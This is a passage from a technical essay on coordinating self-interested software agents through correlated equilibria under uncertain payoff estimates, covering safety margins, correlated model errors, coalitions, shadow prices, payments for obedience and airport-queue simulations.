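In each row, one agent in ten on average has reason to deviate. Correlation makes it more likely that all the agents obey, but also more likely that many deviate together. An airport or computing cluster that can absorb one deviation may not be able to absorb five, so its operator may prefer the first row to the last.

The union bound never overstates the probability for all agents together, however their errors are correlated. The product doesn't overstate it either when the errors are normal and independent or positively correlated, but it can when overestimating one agent goes with underestimating another. In Chicken with κ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, perfectly opposite errors reduce the probability for both agents together from 71% to 68%.

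Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They would have matched 33% of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. If the rankings were independent, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. In the simulation, about 20% got none, although some of them may have been unsuitable. Multiplying probabilities for AI agents also assumes independence, so it can go wrong in the same way.

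These are mistakes by the models, whereas η is the coordinator's mistake about the models. But the coordinator can easily make the same mistake about several agents. For example, if it had relied on the answers Abels and colleagues collected, it would have misjudged models from three developers in the same direction.

Other traits differ more between developers. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) draws that conclusion from tests of 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. A coordinator that has misjudged how cooperative one developer's agents are may therefore be right about another's. Measuring the correlation also requires a choice of baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on what independence should look like and on which models and questions are compared. The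 coordinator should measure only the correlation that its own estimates leave unexplained, because a trait that two agents share adds nothing to the correlation of its errors if it already allows for that trait.

Similar agents are also a problem once they stop following recommendations, because Chicken rewards players for choosing different actions from each other. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that language models coordinate extremely well on the same action, but are worse than humans at keeping their actions different when that is rewarded.

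Agents can each participate at about the right average rate while their choices are strongly correlated. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested groups of four copies of a model that could not communicate. A group did best if about a third of its members participated. When all four copies saw the same random identifier, the average participation rate was about right, but 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini 3.8 Flash groups were unanimous. Independent choices would have made 19% and 22% unanimous. The models were turning the identifier into a number and participating if it was low. When each copy had its own identifier but all four began with the same creation time, participation rose to 95% and 93%, respectively.

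A coordinator that puts the same round number or timestamp in all its messages might produce such unanimity by accident. If the coordinator draws the joint action itself, the agents don't need to randomise. In the same experiments, agents given private random numbers participated exactly when their number was below one third, in all 768 answers.

### Errors that last

In the February simulations, Im and colleagues draw a new error for every airline in each four-minute round, so α describes how often obeying is the better choice over many rounds. But a coordinator's error about an agent often persists. If pushing is worth more to Agent 1 than the coordinator thinks, it will probably still be worth more tomorrow.

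Suppose that α is 90% and an agent faces a recommendation at its limit in each of 100 rounds. The agent will have reason to deviate in ten rounds on average, whether the error is new every round or permanent. If the error is new every round, the chance that the agent never has reason to deviate is 0.003%. If the error is permanent, that chance is 90%, and there is a 10% chance that the agent has reason to deviate in every round.

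Real errors are probably part permanent and part new each round, as when an airline has lasting priorities but also good and bad days. The table for ten agents then also applies to one agent over ten rounds. If half the variance of the error is permanent, the correlation between rounds is 0.5, and the agent has reason to obey in all ten rounds with probability 60%. The coordinator's 90% is an average over agents it cannot tell apart. An agent whose permanent error is zero has reason to obey in 96% of rounds, but one whose permanent error is two standard deviations above average has reason to in only 43%.

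The harm from a permanent error falls on the other agents. If Agent 1 always pushes under the device with equal chances, Agent 2's expected payoff from obeying falls from 5 to 1.33 in every round. Once Agent 2 notices, it will do better by ignoring the coordinator and always yielding, which gives it a payoff of 2.

### Doubts about the other agents

Each incentive constraint assumes that all the other agents obey, but the coordinator's own model allows for the possibility that they won't. Agent 2 might therefore doubt that Agent 1 will obey, even before anything has gone wrong.

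With κ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, an agent told to yield has reason to push with probability 16%. If Agent 1 is told to push, it would lose 1 by yielding if Agent 2 yields as told, but gain 2 if Agent 2 pushes. Its expected loss from deviating therefore falls from 1 to 0.84 · 1 − 0.16 · 2 = 0.52, and the coordinator's confidence in the recommendation falls from 97.7% to about 85%. If Agent 1 is told to yield, the coordinator's confidence instead rises from 84.1% to about 92%, because Agent 2 is now more likely to push, which makes pushing riskier for Agent 1.

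Agent 2 can reason in the same way, which changes its behaviour and gives Agent 1 reason to reconsider. Suppose that each agent knows its own error but knows only the coordinator's probabilities for the other agent's error. Their behaviour is then consistent when each has reason to obey "yield" with probability 85% and "push" with probability 87%. Both figures are still above the stated 84.1%, although "push" has lost most of its margin above that level.

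A device with less slack can fail completely. If σ is 1, the highest attainable confidence is also 84.1%, at κ = 1, and both recommendations are at their limits. Agent 1's doubt about Agent 2 immediately lowers confidence in "push" to 70%. An agent told to yield can no longer be sure that the other will push, so it has more reason to push, which makes obeying "push" even less attractive. The only consistent outcome in which both agents behave alike is that each pushes about 41% of the time whatever it is told, so the recommendations carry no information. Not counting any gain or loss from the act of obeying, each agent gets about 4.27, less than the 4.67 it could expect in the mixed equilibrium without a coordinator.

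Better estimates prevent this collapse. With the same device but σ = 0.5, the stated confidence is 97.7%, and allowing for mutual doubt lowers it only to 97.3% after "yield" and 96.7% after "push". The coordinator can make this calculation before publishing a device, and should whenever α is well below 100%.

### How much a deviation gains

A chance constraint treats a gain of 0.001 from deviating as a failure, just like a gain of 1. With κ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, when an agent told to yield has reason to push instead, it gains about 0.26 on average by pushing.

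An approximate correlated equilibrium instead requires that no agent can gain more than some small amount ε by deviating. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two reasons for using approximate equilibria: players may tolerate small losses, and their strategies may be computed only roughly.

The nominal device meets this standard without any margin, since no agent can gain more than twice the largest payoff error by deviating. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues show that, with high probability, every equilibrium of the true game is an approximate equilibrium of the estimated one, so a full search for approximate equilibria misses none of the true game's equilibria.

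This standard limits the deviating agent's gain to ε but does not limit what the others lose. In Chicken, one agent can make a tiny gain by deviating while the other loses most of its payoff. Approximate equilibrium is therefore enough only if agents ignore small gains. A person may not bother to look for them, but a software agent can compare its options with very little computation.

If the coordinator has good reason to think agents ignore gains below ε, it can combine the two standards by requiring that the gain stay below ε with probability α. The constraint becomes g + κ ≤ ε, so each unit of tolerance reduces the required margin by one unit. With σ = 0.5 and α = 90%, a tolerance of 0.2 reduces the margin from 0.64 to 0.44.

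Tolerance can also raise payoffs. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) defines the exploitability of a device as the largest gain from any individual deviation, and computes the highest total payoff at each level of exploitability. In that paper, an agent chooses its deviation before it hears a recommendation. If the limit instead applies after each recommendation, and the coordinator knows the payoffs, allowing gains of up to 0.25 in Chicken raises the payoff per agent from 5.25 to 5.40. Allowing gains of up to 1 raises it to 6, because both agents can then always yield.

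In *Actively Learning to Coordinate in Convex Games via Approximate Correlated Equilibrium* (2025), the coordinator proposes a device, each player privately reports how much it could gain by deviating, and the coordinator uses these reports to search for a better device. This method requires honest reports but no estimate of the players' full objectives.

### Agents that deviate together

All these probabilities concern agents that deviate alone. A strong correlated equilibrium also rules out joint deviations. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) defines it so that the members of a coalition may share their recommendations and agree on a joint plan, but no such plan benefits every member.

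The best device for Chicken does not meet this standard, because the two agents could agree to yield every time and get 6 each instead of 5.25. Without a binding contract, though, each would break that agreement by pushing. A coalition-proof correlated equilibrium is a device from which no group has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members. A group's deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group among its members would want to break away from it. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) describes the idea as suited to players who can talk but cannot make binding commitments.

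The best device for Chicken is coalition-proof, since no other correlated equilibrium gives both agents more. Adding a safety margin can change this. At κ = 0.5, each agent gets 5. The agents know their own payoffs and need no margin, so with another mediator they both trusted, they could switch to the best device and get 5.25 each. A coordinator that wants a high total payoff would not object to the switch, but one with other goals might.

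Coalitions can do more harm when they leave someone out. Suppose each of three agents can either rest, for a payoff of 1, or propose a joint job to one of the others. Two agents that propose to each other get 3 each, and an agent whose proposal is not returned gets 0. For fairness, the coordinator picks one of the three pairs at random and tells the third agent to rest. Each agent's expected payoff is 2.33, and any agent that deviates alone loses at least 1. With σ = 0.5, every incentive constraint holds with at least 97.7% confidence. Yet Agents 1 and 2 can ignore the coordinator and always work together, for 3 each. Neither would gain by leaving this arrangement, and Agent 3's best option is to rest for 1.

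If agents can pay each other, no device for this game is safe. The three agents together can never get more than 7, so some pair always expects at most 4.67 in total. That pair could get 6 by working together. For example, Agent 3 could offer Agent 1 a payment to abandon Agent 2. Software agents can easily make such payments.

Liu and colleagues prove that even coalition-proof equilibria may not exist in games with three players, at least when coalitions choose their deviations before hearing any recommendations. They therefore look for the device that minimises the largest average gain per member that any coalition can get by deviating. Such a device always exists. In the example, it is the fair lottery, under which a pair can gain 0.67 per member. If the coordinator always chose Agents 1 and 2, Agent 3 could pair up with either of them for an average gain of 1 each.

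A coordinator could add a safety margin against coalitions too, but ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and the margins would depend on how the errors in its estimates for the members are related. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the coordinator estimates that two agents would each lose 0.64 from a joint deviation. If the errors are independent, the probability that both agents would in fact gain is 1%. If the agents run on the same model and the coordinator has made the same error about both, it is 10%.

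## Setting the confidence level and deciding what to learn next

A larger safety margin lowers the agents' payoffs, so the highest attainable confidence level is not always the best choice. The best level depends on how much payoff the agents lose to the margin and on what happens after a deviation.

### The best level in Chicken

In a game of Chicken with σ = 0.5 for each agent and independent errors, assume that both agents abandon the device and play the mixed equilibrium, for 4.67 each, if either would profit from deviating. At a confidence level of α, both agents have reason to obey with probability α². At 84.1%, this probability is 0.71 and the device gives each agent 5 when both obey, so each agent's expected payoff is 0.71 · 5 + 0.29 · 4.67 = 4.90.

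The last column of the table assumes a worse response, in which an agent with a reason to deviate pushes every time and the other keeps obeying unless it also has a reason to deviate.

| Confidence level α | Margin κ | Payoff if both obey | Expected payoff with the mixed equilibrium as fallback | Expected payoff if deviators always push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5.25 | 4.81 | 3.00 |
| 69.1% | 0.25 | 5.12 | 4.88 | 3.80 |
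| 84.1% | 0.5 | 5.00 | 4.90 | 4.34 |
| 93.3% | 0.75 | 4.89 | 4.87 | 4.62 |
| 97.7% | 1 | 4.80 | 4.79 | 4.70 |

With the fallback, the best confidence level is about 82%, and 97.7% is worse than no margin. Any level between 75% and 90% comes within 0.02 of the best payoff. If deviators always push, the coordinator should choose the highest attainable confidence. Even then, the agents expect only 0.04 more than they would get from the mixed equilibrium without a coordinator.

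Better estimates justify a higher confidence level, because each increase in confidence requires a smaller sacrifice when σ is smaller. With the fallback, the best level is about 64% when σ is 1 and about 98% when σ is 0.1.

### A price for deviations

In their March paper, Im and colleagues describe this trade-off with a constant penalty C for deviation. In terms of payoffs, the coordinator maximises

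V(α) − (1 − α) · C

where V(α) is the payoff when everyone obeys. The coordinator should raise α until a further increase would cost as much in payoff as it saves in penalties. In Chicken with σ = 0.5, one more percentage point of confidence costs each agent about 0.007 at a level of 50%, 0.009 at 84.1%, and 0.033 just below the limit of 97.7%. A penalty of 0.92 per agent therefore makes 84.1% the best level. If the penalty is below 0.68, no margin is worth its cost, and if it is above 3.34, the coordinator should choose the highest attainable confidence.

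Im and colleagues offer the constant penalty only as an illustration. It treats 1 − α as the probability of a deviation, but that figure is usually too low when there are several agents. The loss from a deviation also depends on the device. If the agents fall back on the mixed equilibrium, each loses 0.58 under the nominal device but only 0.13 under the device with the largest margin.

Power engineers face a similar choice when they hold reserves against sudden changes in wind power. *An Adjustable Chance-Constrained Approach for Flexible Ramping Capacity Allocation* (2017) notes that a fixed confidence level can be very expensive or even impossible to meet. Its method instead chooses the level and the reserves together to minimise total cost. This requires an estimate of what a shortfall would cost. A coordinator would likewise have to estimate the loss from a deviation, and the table shows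 how much that loss depends on what the other agents do next.

The airport simulations from February also suggest an intermediate optimum, though less clearly. Im and colleagues varied α from 30% to 99% with six airlines and σ = 20. As α rose from 30% to 75%, deviations became rarer and median delay costs fell. Above 75%, the results depended on how the coordinator computed its recommendations, and they conclude only that there seems to be a "sweet spot". In a simulated hour of traffic with σ = 100, a coordinator that ignored its errors sometimes produced less total delay than one that allowed for them. Airlines deviated from its recommendations more often, but it could recommend efficient plans that a safety margin would have ruled out.

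### Shadow prices

The coordinator can use the linear program it has already solved to find out how much each margin reduces the total payoff. Every constraint in a linear program has a dual variable, or shadow price, written λ, which is the rate at which the best attainable total payoff would rise if the constraint were relaxed slightly. A constraint with slack has a shadow price of zero, because relaxing it would not change that payoff. Standard solvers report shadow prices together with the solution.

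In Chicken with κ = 0.5, the constraints after "yield" hold with equality. Relaxing each of them by 0.01 would let the coordinator raise the probability of mutual yielding by 0.0044 and the total payoff by 0.0133. Each constraint contributes half of the payoff gain, so its shadow price λ is 0.0067/0.01, or 2/3. The constraints after "push" have slack, so their shadow price is zero.

Each constraint multiplies the margin by π, the probability that the coordinator makes the recommendation that the constraint covers. Raising κ by a small amount therefore tightens the constraint by π times that amount and lowers the total payoff by λπ times that amount. Under the device with κ = 0.5, the coordinator tells each agent to yield with probability 2/3, so λπ is 4/9.

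Since κ = σ · Φ⁻¹(α), the coordinator can translate this cost into the effects of σ and α. Let W be the best total payoff, q the quantile Φ⁻¹(α), and φ the density of the standard normal distribution. Then

∂W/∂σᵢ = −q · Σ λπ, summed over the constraints of agent i

∂W/∂α = −(1/φ(q)) · Σ σλπ, summed over the constraints of all agents

At a confidence level of 50%, q is zero, so slightly better estimates do not improve the device. At higher levels, reducing σ raises the payoff in proportion to q.

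The quantile q rises with α at a rate of 1/φ(q). This rate is 2.5 at a confidence level of 50%, 9.7 at 95% and 37.5 at 99%, so the last percentage points of confidence raise the quantile much more than those near 50%.

### Very high confidence

When the confidence level is already close to 100%, it is more natural to ask how much it costs to halve the chance of failure. Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, ask this about an electricity distributor that wants to reduce the chance of excessive power cuts from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. They prove that, for a broad class of problems, how fast the cost grows as the allowed chance of failure shrinks depends mainly on how likely each uncertain quantity is to take extreme values. How these quantities vary together affects the level of the cost but not its growth rate.

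If the errors are normal, the coordinator needs a margin only 6.5% larger for the same improvement. If it knows only their mean and variance, it has to use the Chebyshev margin, which grows by 41%. Deo and Murthy find that protecting against every distribution with given moments, as this margin does, can make high reliability exponentially more expensive than necessary. An electricity distributor can at least buy more capacity, but no device gives a coordinator in Chicken a margin above 1.

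The data also limit how much confidence the coordinator can claim. With N observations of its errors, it cannot verify a failure probability below 1/N unless it assumes something about the shape of their distribution. In a transport example with 1,000 observations, Deo and Murthy found that solutions fitted directly to the data fell well short of the target whenever the permitted failure probability was below 1%. A coordinator that has checked its estimates against 100 known payoffs can therefore state a confidence level of 99.9% only if it trusts its model of the errors.

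### Which agent to study

A coordinator with a limited research budget has to decide whose objective to investigate. In the March paper, Im and colleagues give each incentive constraint a score:

InfoGain = σ · λ · π

Multiplying the score by q gives a first-order estimate of how much the total payoff would rise if the coordinator removed the margin from that constraint. A large error in a constraint with slack scores zero, and so does an error about a recommendation the coordinator never makes.

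In Chicken with σ = 0.5 and α = 84.1%, q is 1 and each "yield" constraint has a score of 0.5 · 2/3 · 2/3 = 0.222. The estimated gain from removing all error is therefore 0.444 for the pair, or 0.222 per agent. The exact gain is 0.25 per agent, as each payoff rises from 5 to 5.25. The estimate is slightly low because, in this case, a unit of margin lowers payoffs more when the margin is small.

The score is more useful when the agents differ. Suppose σ is 0.8 for Agent 1 and 0.4 for Agent 2, again with α = 84.1%. Agent 1's score is 0.44 and Agent 2's is 0.12. Removing the error about Agent 1 would actually raise the total payoff by 0.37, compared with 0.11 for Agent 2. Studying Agent 1 is more than three times as valuable, although its σ is only twice as large.

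Research that removed the error about Agent 1 would raise the pair's total payoff but lower Agent 2's. With the current estimates, the larger margin for Agent 1 favours Agent 2, so Agent 1 expects 4.48 and Agent 2 expects 5.41. Without the error, they would expect 5.53 and 4.74 respectively.

Im and colleagues' model has only one error η per agent, so an investigator who learned η for one of an agent's deviations would know it for all of that agent's deviations. The coordinator should therefore add up the scores of each agent's constraints and compare agents. Ranking single constraints, as Im and colleagues do, would be right only if each constraint had its own error.

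The score can also be zero for a constraint that limits confidence. In Chicken, the "push" constraints have slack until κ reaches 1, so they score zero even just below that limit, although they rule out any larger margin. A coordinator that wants more than the highest attainable confidence has to identify the constraints that prevent it, even if they score zero. More generally, the derivatives hold only for changes small enough that the same constraints remain binding.

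The score also makes the simplifying assumption that a study would confirm the current estimate. An actual study would reveal η and shift the estimate. If it showed an error of +0.5 for both agents, the coordinator would still need its current device, and the agents would still get 5 each. If it showed −0.5 for both, the coordinator could tell both agents to yield 71% of the time, and they would get 5.57 each.

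The score measures only the increase in payoff at a fixed confidence level, but the coordinator can also use better estimates to raise confidence. Suppose it halves σ from 0.5 to 0.25. It can keep α at 84.1% and raise the payoff from obedience to 5.12, or keep the payoff at 5 and raise α to 97.7%. With the mixed equilibrium as the fallback, either choice gives an expected payoff of 4.99. Raising both α and the payoff by smaller amounts is slightly better, giving an expected payoff of 5.01 when α is about 92%.

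### The vertiport experiment

Im and colleagues tested both the trade-off and the score in a simulation of vertiports, landing and take-off sites for small aircraft. The agents were three queues of arriving aircraft. Each queue could occupy or yield each of two vertiports, so it had four possible actions, and the three queues together had 64 joint actions. In the main test, a queue received a penalty of 5 for yielding a vertiport, and occupying one imposed a penalty of 10 on every other queue there.

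The researchers ran 100 trials. In each, they drew a σ between 0 and 1.6 minutes for every queue and computed devices at six confidence levels from 66% to 99.9%. They then drew 100 sets of errors for each device and let the queues respond. As the confidence level α rose, the queues deviated less often, but the recommended plans cost more. The realised cost was 30–35% lower than under the nominal device at intermediate levels, but rose again at the highest levels.

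To test the score, they set α at 90%, removed the margins from five of the 36 incentive constraints, and solved the program again. They chose the five constraints at random, by σ alone, by λ alone, or by InfoGain. InfoGain gave the lowest cost for every congestion penalty they tried. The improvement reached about 4.5% when the penalty for sharing a vertiport was 10, but was small at lower penalties.

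The researchers generated the agents and their errors from the same model the coordinator used. The experiment can therefore show how the method performs when its assumptions are true, but not whether real operators have normally distributed errors or respond to incentives as the model assumes.

The published costs are also hard to reconcile with these results. With a sharing penalty of 10, the total cost is lowest when each vertiport has exactly one queue. From that assignment, a queue's cost rises by 5 if it gives up its vertiport. It also rises by 5, from 5 to 10, if the queue moves into an occupied one. In their September paper, Im and colleagues prove that assignments of this kind satisfy any margin up to the smaller of these two increases. The largest margin in the experiment was 1.6 · 3.09 = 4.94, which is below 5.

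The nominal device should therefore have satisfied every margin already, so neither raising the confidence level nor removing margins should have changed the result. A queue would have deviated only if its error exceeded 5, which happens in fewer than one in a thousand draws even at the largest σ. The published costs also imply that removing margins at α = 90% can help only if the sharing penalty is below about 7, but the reported benefit was greatest at 10. Probably either the simulation used different costs or errors from those in the paper, or the solver did not find the best devices. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the reported percentages are weak evidence about the size of the benefit, though the sensitivity formulas do not depend on them.

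### Paying for obedience

When no device offers enough confidence, the coordinator can add money. Suppose it pays an agent a bonus t each time the agent follows a recommendation. The true deviation gain falls from g + η to g + η − t, and the chance constraint becomes

g + κ − t ≤ 0

With a bonus of t, the coordinator can solve the same linear program with κ − t in place of κ. In Chicken with equal errors, κ − t can be at most 1, so the bonus raises the highest attainable confidence from Φ(1/σ) to Φ((1 + t)/σ). With σ = 1, a bonus of 0.28 raises this limit from 84.1% to 90%, a bonus of 0.645 raises it to 95%, and a bonus of 1.33 raises it to 99%.

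The coordinator can also use the shadow price to decide whether a bonus is worth paying when a device already exists. Offering t for following one recommendation costs π · t on average. It relaxes the corresponding constraint by π · t, which raises the total payoff by about λ · π · t. If the coordinator values money and the agents' payoffs equally, and does not count the bonus as a benefit to the agents, it should pay only if λ is greater than 1. If an agent has several alternatives to a recommendation, one bonus relaxes the constraints for all of them, so their shadow prices add up.

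In Chicken, λ for a "yield" constraint is 3/(4 + κ), which is at most 0.75 when the margin is not negative, so paying agents only to make mutual yielding more frequent is not worth it. Paying for 95% confidence with σ = 1 is also expensive. A bonus of 0.645 per agent per round allows a device that gives each agent 4.80, only 0.13 more than the mixed equilibrium. These payments make sense if a deviation would also harm others, such as customers who depend on the computing cluster.

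Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, studied how little an outsider can pay to steer agents when it knows their payoffs and can promise them money. To make a joint action dominant, so that each agent's part in it is best whatever the others do, the outsider has to pay the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating while the others comply. For mutual yielding in Chicken, each agent could gain 1, so the outsider pays 2. Subtracting this from the total payoff of 12 leaves 10, less than the 10.5 that the best device achieves without payments.

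Some promises cost nothing because they apply only to outcomes that the agents will avoid. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, two agents choose between a fast and a slow service provider, and sharing a provider halves its speed. The outsider promises 10 to Agent 1 if both choose the fast provider, and 10 to Agent 2 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 then always does best with the fast provider and Agent 2 with the slow one, so they choose different providers and the outsider pays nothing.

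A coordinator can use such promises to reduce an agent's doubts about the others. In Chicken, an agent told to push might worry that the other will ignore "yield" and cause a collision. If the coordinator promises to pay it 3 if that happens, pushing brings 1 more than yielding whether or not the other agent obeys. With κ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the other agent has reason to ignore "yield" only 2.3% of the time, so the promise costs about 0.07 on average for each recommendation to push.

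Promises of this kind cannot replace the safety margin. The margin has to make obeying the better choice when all the others obey, and a bonus promised for obeying would then have to be paid. Zhang and colleagues therefore use actual payments. In their correlated equilibrium with payments, the coordinator chooses both the device and the payment rule to maximise its own utility minus what it pays. They prove that, against some no-regret learners, no coordinator can achieve a higher long-run average value than this equilibrium gives, even if it knows every payoff. The extra 2ε in their scheme equals the margin for payoffs known to within ε, so κ − t is zero and the device needs no margin of its own.

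A coordinator that can either pay agents or study them should compare the recurring expense of bonuses with the one-time expense of a study. In Chicken with σ = 1, bonuses for 95% confidence cost 1.29 per round for the two agents together. A study that reduced σ to 0.61 would make these bonuses unnecessary. If the study cost 100, it would recover its cost after 78 rounds, provided the agents' objectives stayed the same for that long.

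## Computing recommendations for many agents

In every program so far, the coordinator chooses a probability for each joint action. With n agents and m actions each, there are mⁿ of these probabilities. Twenty agents with two actions each have about a million joint actions, and forty have more than a trillion. But forty agents with two actions each have only 80 incentive constraints.

Finding some correlated equilibrium is often much easier than finding the best one. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, gave fast algorithms for many classes of games that have a compact description, such as congestion games. But in several of these classes, finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard. Finding any correlated equilibrium can also be hard when each agent has a huge number of actions. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness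 of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) proves that in polytope games, which allow such large action sets, finding even an approximate correlated equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

Agents that learn from regret can also reach a correlated equilibrium without anyone solving an optimization problem. But the coordinator then cannot choose which equilibrium they reach, as Im, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Coordination in Noncooperative Multiplayer Matrix Games via Reduced Rank Correlated Equilibria*. The paper proposes a shortcut that lets the coordinator choose.

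### Mixing equilibria

In the shortcut, called the reduced-rank method, the coordinator first finds several Nash equilibria, then chooses how often to recommend each one. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies the incentive constraints, and every mixture of Nash equilibria does too, because the constraints are linear. The only unknowns in the second step are the weights of the mixture.

Im and colleagues tested the reduced-rank method with exact payoffs in a simulation of aircraft queues competing for runways. Their solver for the full program ran out of memory above 512 joint actions, while the reduced-rank method handled 2,097,152. Where they could compare the two, the reduced-rank method's average delay cost was at most 0.066% higher. This was an easy test because giving each runway to one queue was both efficient and an equilibrium. They also found that random search finds a smaller share of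 the equilibria as games grow, which makes the mixtures less fair.

With a positive safety margin, the coordinator can use only pure equilibria, in which no agent randomises. An agent that randomises is indifferent between the actions it uses, so it would lose nothing by switching between them. The 2026 papers therefore look for joint actions where, by the coordinator's estimates, each agent i would lose at least κᵢ by switching to any other action. Im and colleagues call such a joint action a chance-constrained pure Nash equilibrium. A shorter name is "surviving equilibrium".

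Any mixture of surviving equilibria is a CC-CE, and the proof takes three steps:

1. Take one agent i, one recommended action aᵢ and one alternative bᵢ. The incentive constraint adds up, over all joint actions in which agent i plays aᵢ, the probability of the joint action times the sum of the estimated gain from switching and κᵢ.
2. The device gives positive probability only to surviving equilibria. In each of them the estimated gain is −κᵢ or less, so the gain plus κᵢ is at most zero.
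3. A sum of such terms, weighted by probabilities, is also at most zero, so the constraint holds.

The second step holds for each joint action separately, not just on average, so an agent would have the same reason to obey if it knew every agent's recommendation. The coordinator could therefore announce the whole draw publicly, and agents could show each other their recommendations without harm.

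The first step of the method can still require a lot of computation. Checking one joint action takes only n(m − 1) comparisons, but there are mⁿ joint actions to check. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (2011) proves that deciding whether a compactly described game has any pure equilibrium is NP-complete. The decision is easy if the full payoff table is available, but that table has mⁿ entries for each agent.

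A game may also have no pure equilibrium. *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2025) considers games whose payoffs are independent random draws. As the number of agents grows, the probability that a pure equilibrium exists approaches 63%. If agents ignore gains below some fixed amount, however small, the probability approaches 100%.

A safety margin reduces the expected number of pure equilibria. Suppose each of n agents has two actions, with payoffs drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In a given joint action, the probability that an agent would lose at least κ by switching actions is (1 − κ)²/2. Multiplying over the agents and then by the 2ⁿ joint actions gives an expected (1 − κ)²ⁿ equilibria that satisfy the margin. For ten agents and a margin of 0.1, this is about 0.12, so the chance that one exists is at most about 12%. Real coordination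 problems have more structure than random games, and some classes, such as potential games, always have a pure equilibrium, though it may not satisfy the margin.

### What the mixture gives up

A CC-CE need not be a mixture of surviving equilibria, so the converse of the result is false. In Chicken, the full program sometimes recommends mutual yielding, which is not an equilibrium. The reduced-rank method is limited to the two outcomes in which one agent pushes and the other yields. Both survive every margin up to 1, and alternating between them gives each agent 4.5.

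The full program gives 5.25 without a margin and 4.80 with a margin of 1, while the reduced-rank method gives 4.5 in both cases. The loss from using the reduced-rank method therefore falls from 0.75 to 0.30, because uncertainty rules out many of the devices that only the full program can use. Even so, 4.5 is less than the 4.67 that the agents can expect in the mixed equilibrium without a coordinator.

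The alternating device does have more slack. An agent told to push expects to lose 1 by disobeying, and an agent told to yield expects to lose 2. The table shows the effect when σ is 0.5, each agent has a new, independent error every round, and each disobeys only when its error makes that profitable. The payoffs shown exclude the errors.

| Device | Payoff if both obey | Both obey in a given round | Average payoff including deviations |
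|---|---|---|---|
| Full program, α = 50% | 5.25 | 37% | 3.03 |
| Full program, α = 84.1% | 5.00 | 78% | 4.37 |
| Full program, α = 97.7% | 4.80 | 96% | 4.73 |
| Alternating device, any α up to 97.7% | 4.50 | 98% | 4.53 |

A coordinator that asks for 84.1% confidence does better with the alternating device, even though that device's calculated performance is worse. The full program does better still if the coordinator raises the confidence level α to 97.7%. Agents obey the reduced-rank method's recommendations more often than the coordinator requested because the method leaves out devices that only just satisfy the constraints.

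If the coordinator only wants the highest total payoff, mixing equilibria does not help. The average of several totals is never higher than the largest, so the program puts all the weight on the best surviving equilibrium unless there is a tie. Mixing is useful for other goals, such as fairness. In Chicken, always telling Agent 1 to push gives payoffs of 7 and 2, while alternating which agent is told to push gives each an average of 4.5.

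The loss can be much larger in other games. *On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2012) compares the highest total payoff in a correlated equilibrium with the highest in a Nash equilibrium, for games without negative payoffs. The ratio is at most 4/3 when two agents have two actions each, but it has no upper limit once there is a third agent or one of the two has a third action. Im and colleagues describe bounds on the loss from their method as an open question. Ashlagi and colleagues' result implies that, at least without margins, any such bound must be specific to a class of games.

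### The airport experiments

The virtual-queue simulations from February and April 2026 test the method on a problem with less convenient structure. Every four minutes, each airline decides which of its waiting aircraft should leave the gate. Two runways can each serve two aircraft in that time. Releasing more than four aircraft at once congests the taxiways and adds a penalty equal to the square of the excess. Delays above ten minutes are also squared. Airlines give more weight to delays of large aircraft than of small ones, whereas the coordinator weights all aircraft equally, so their interests differ somewhat.

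Im and colleagues varied the confidence level, the number of waiting aircraft (from 6 to 14) and σ (from 0 to 45), with 100 trials for each setting. Fourteen aircraft every four minutes is 210 an hour, about twice the departure rate of Atlanta's airport.

The full program took longer than the four minutes available once there were nine aircraft, while the reduced-rank method stayed well within that time even with 14. But nine aircraft produce a small linear program, with only 512 joint actions. In September, with a different solver, computer and game, Im and colleagues solved full programs with 32,768 joint actions in a median of 20 seconds. The slowness at nine aircraft therefore probably reflects the software more than the problem itself. Even with a faster solver, the full program would eventually take too long, because each additional aircraft doubles the number of joint actions.

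The reduced-rank method did not avoid this growth either. To find the surviving equilibria, Im and colleagues checked every joint action, and with 14 aircraft there are 16,384. The method was faster because it checked them one at a time instead of putting them all into one program.

With little traffic, all the methods produced similar delays. As traffic increased, delays rose sharply under the current first-come, first-served practice, in which each airline releases its aircraft in order of scheduled departure. With eight or nine aircraft, the full program did about as well as a controller with complete authority over them, and the reduced-rank method did slightly worse.

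The researchers also simulated about an hour of traffic, with aircraft arriving slightly faster than the runways could serve them. With exact estimates, the methods based on correlated equilibria reduced total delay by 7.1% to 8.9% compared with first come, first served. Across the settings with and without errors, the reduction was about 6.0% to 7.4%. All these runs used the same traffic schedule, so they do not show how much the benefit varies from hour to hour.

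The methods differed more in how often airlines disobeyed their recommendations. The table gives the share of trials in which at least one of six airlines did so.

| Method | α = 90%, σ varied | σ = 20, α varied |
|---|---|---|
| Full program with margins | Roughly 10%, rising with σ | High at first, falling as α rises |
| Reduced-rank method without margins | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Reduced-rank method with margins | Near zero | Near zero once α reaches 75% |

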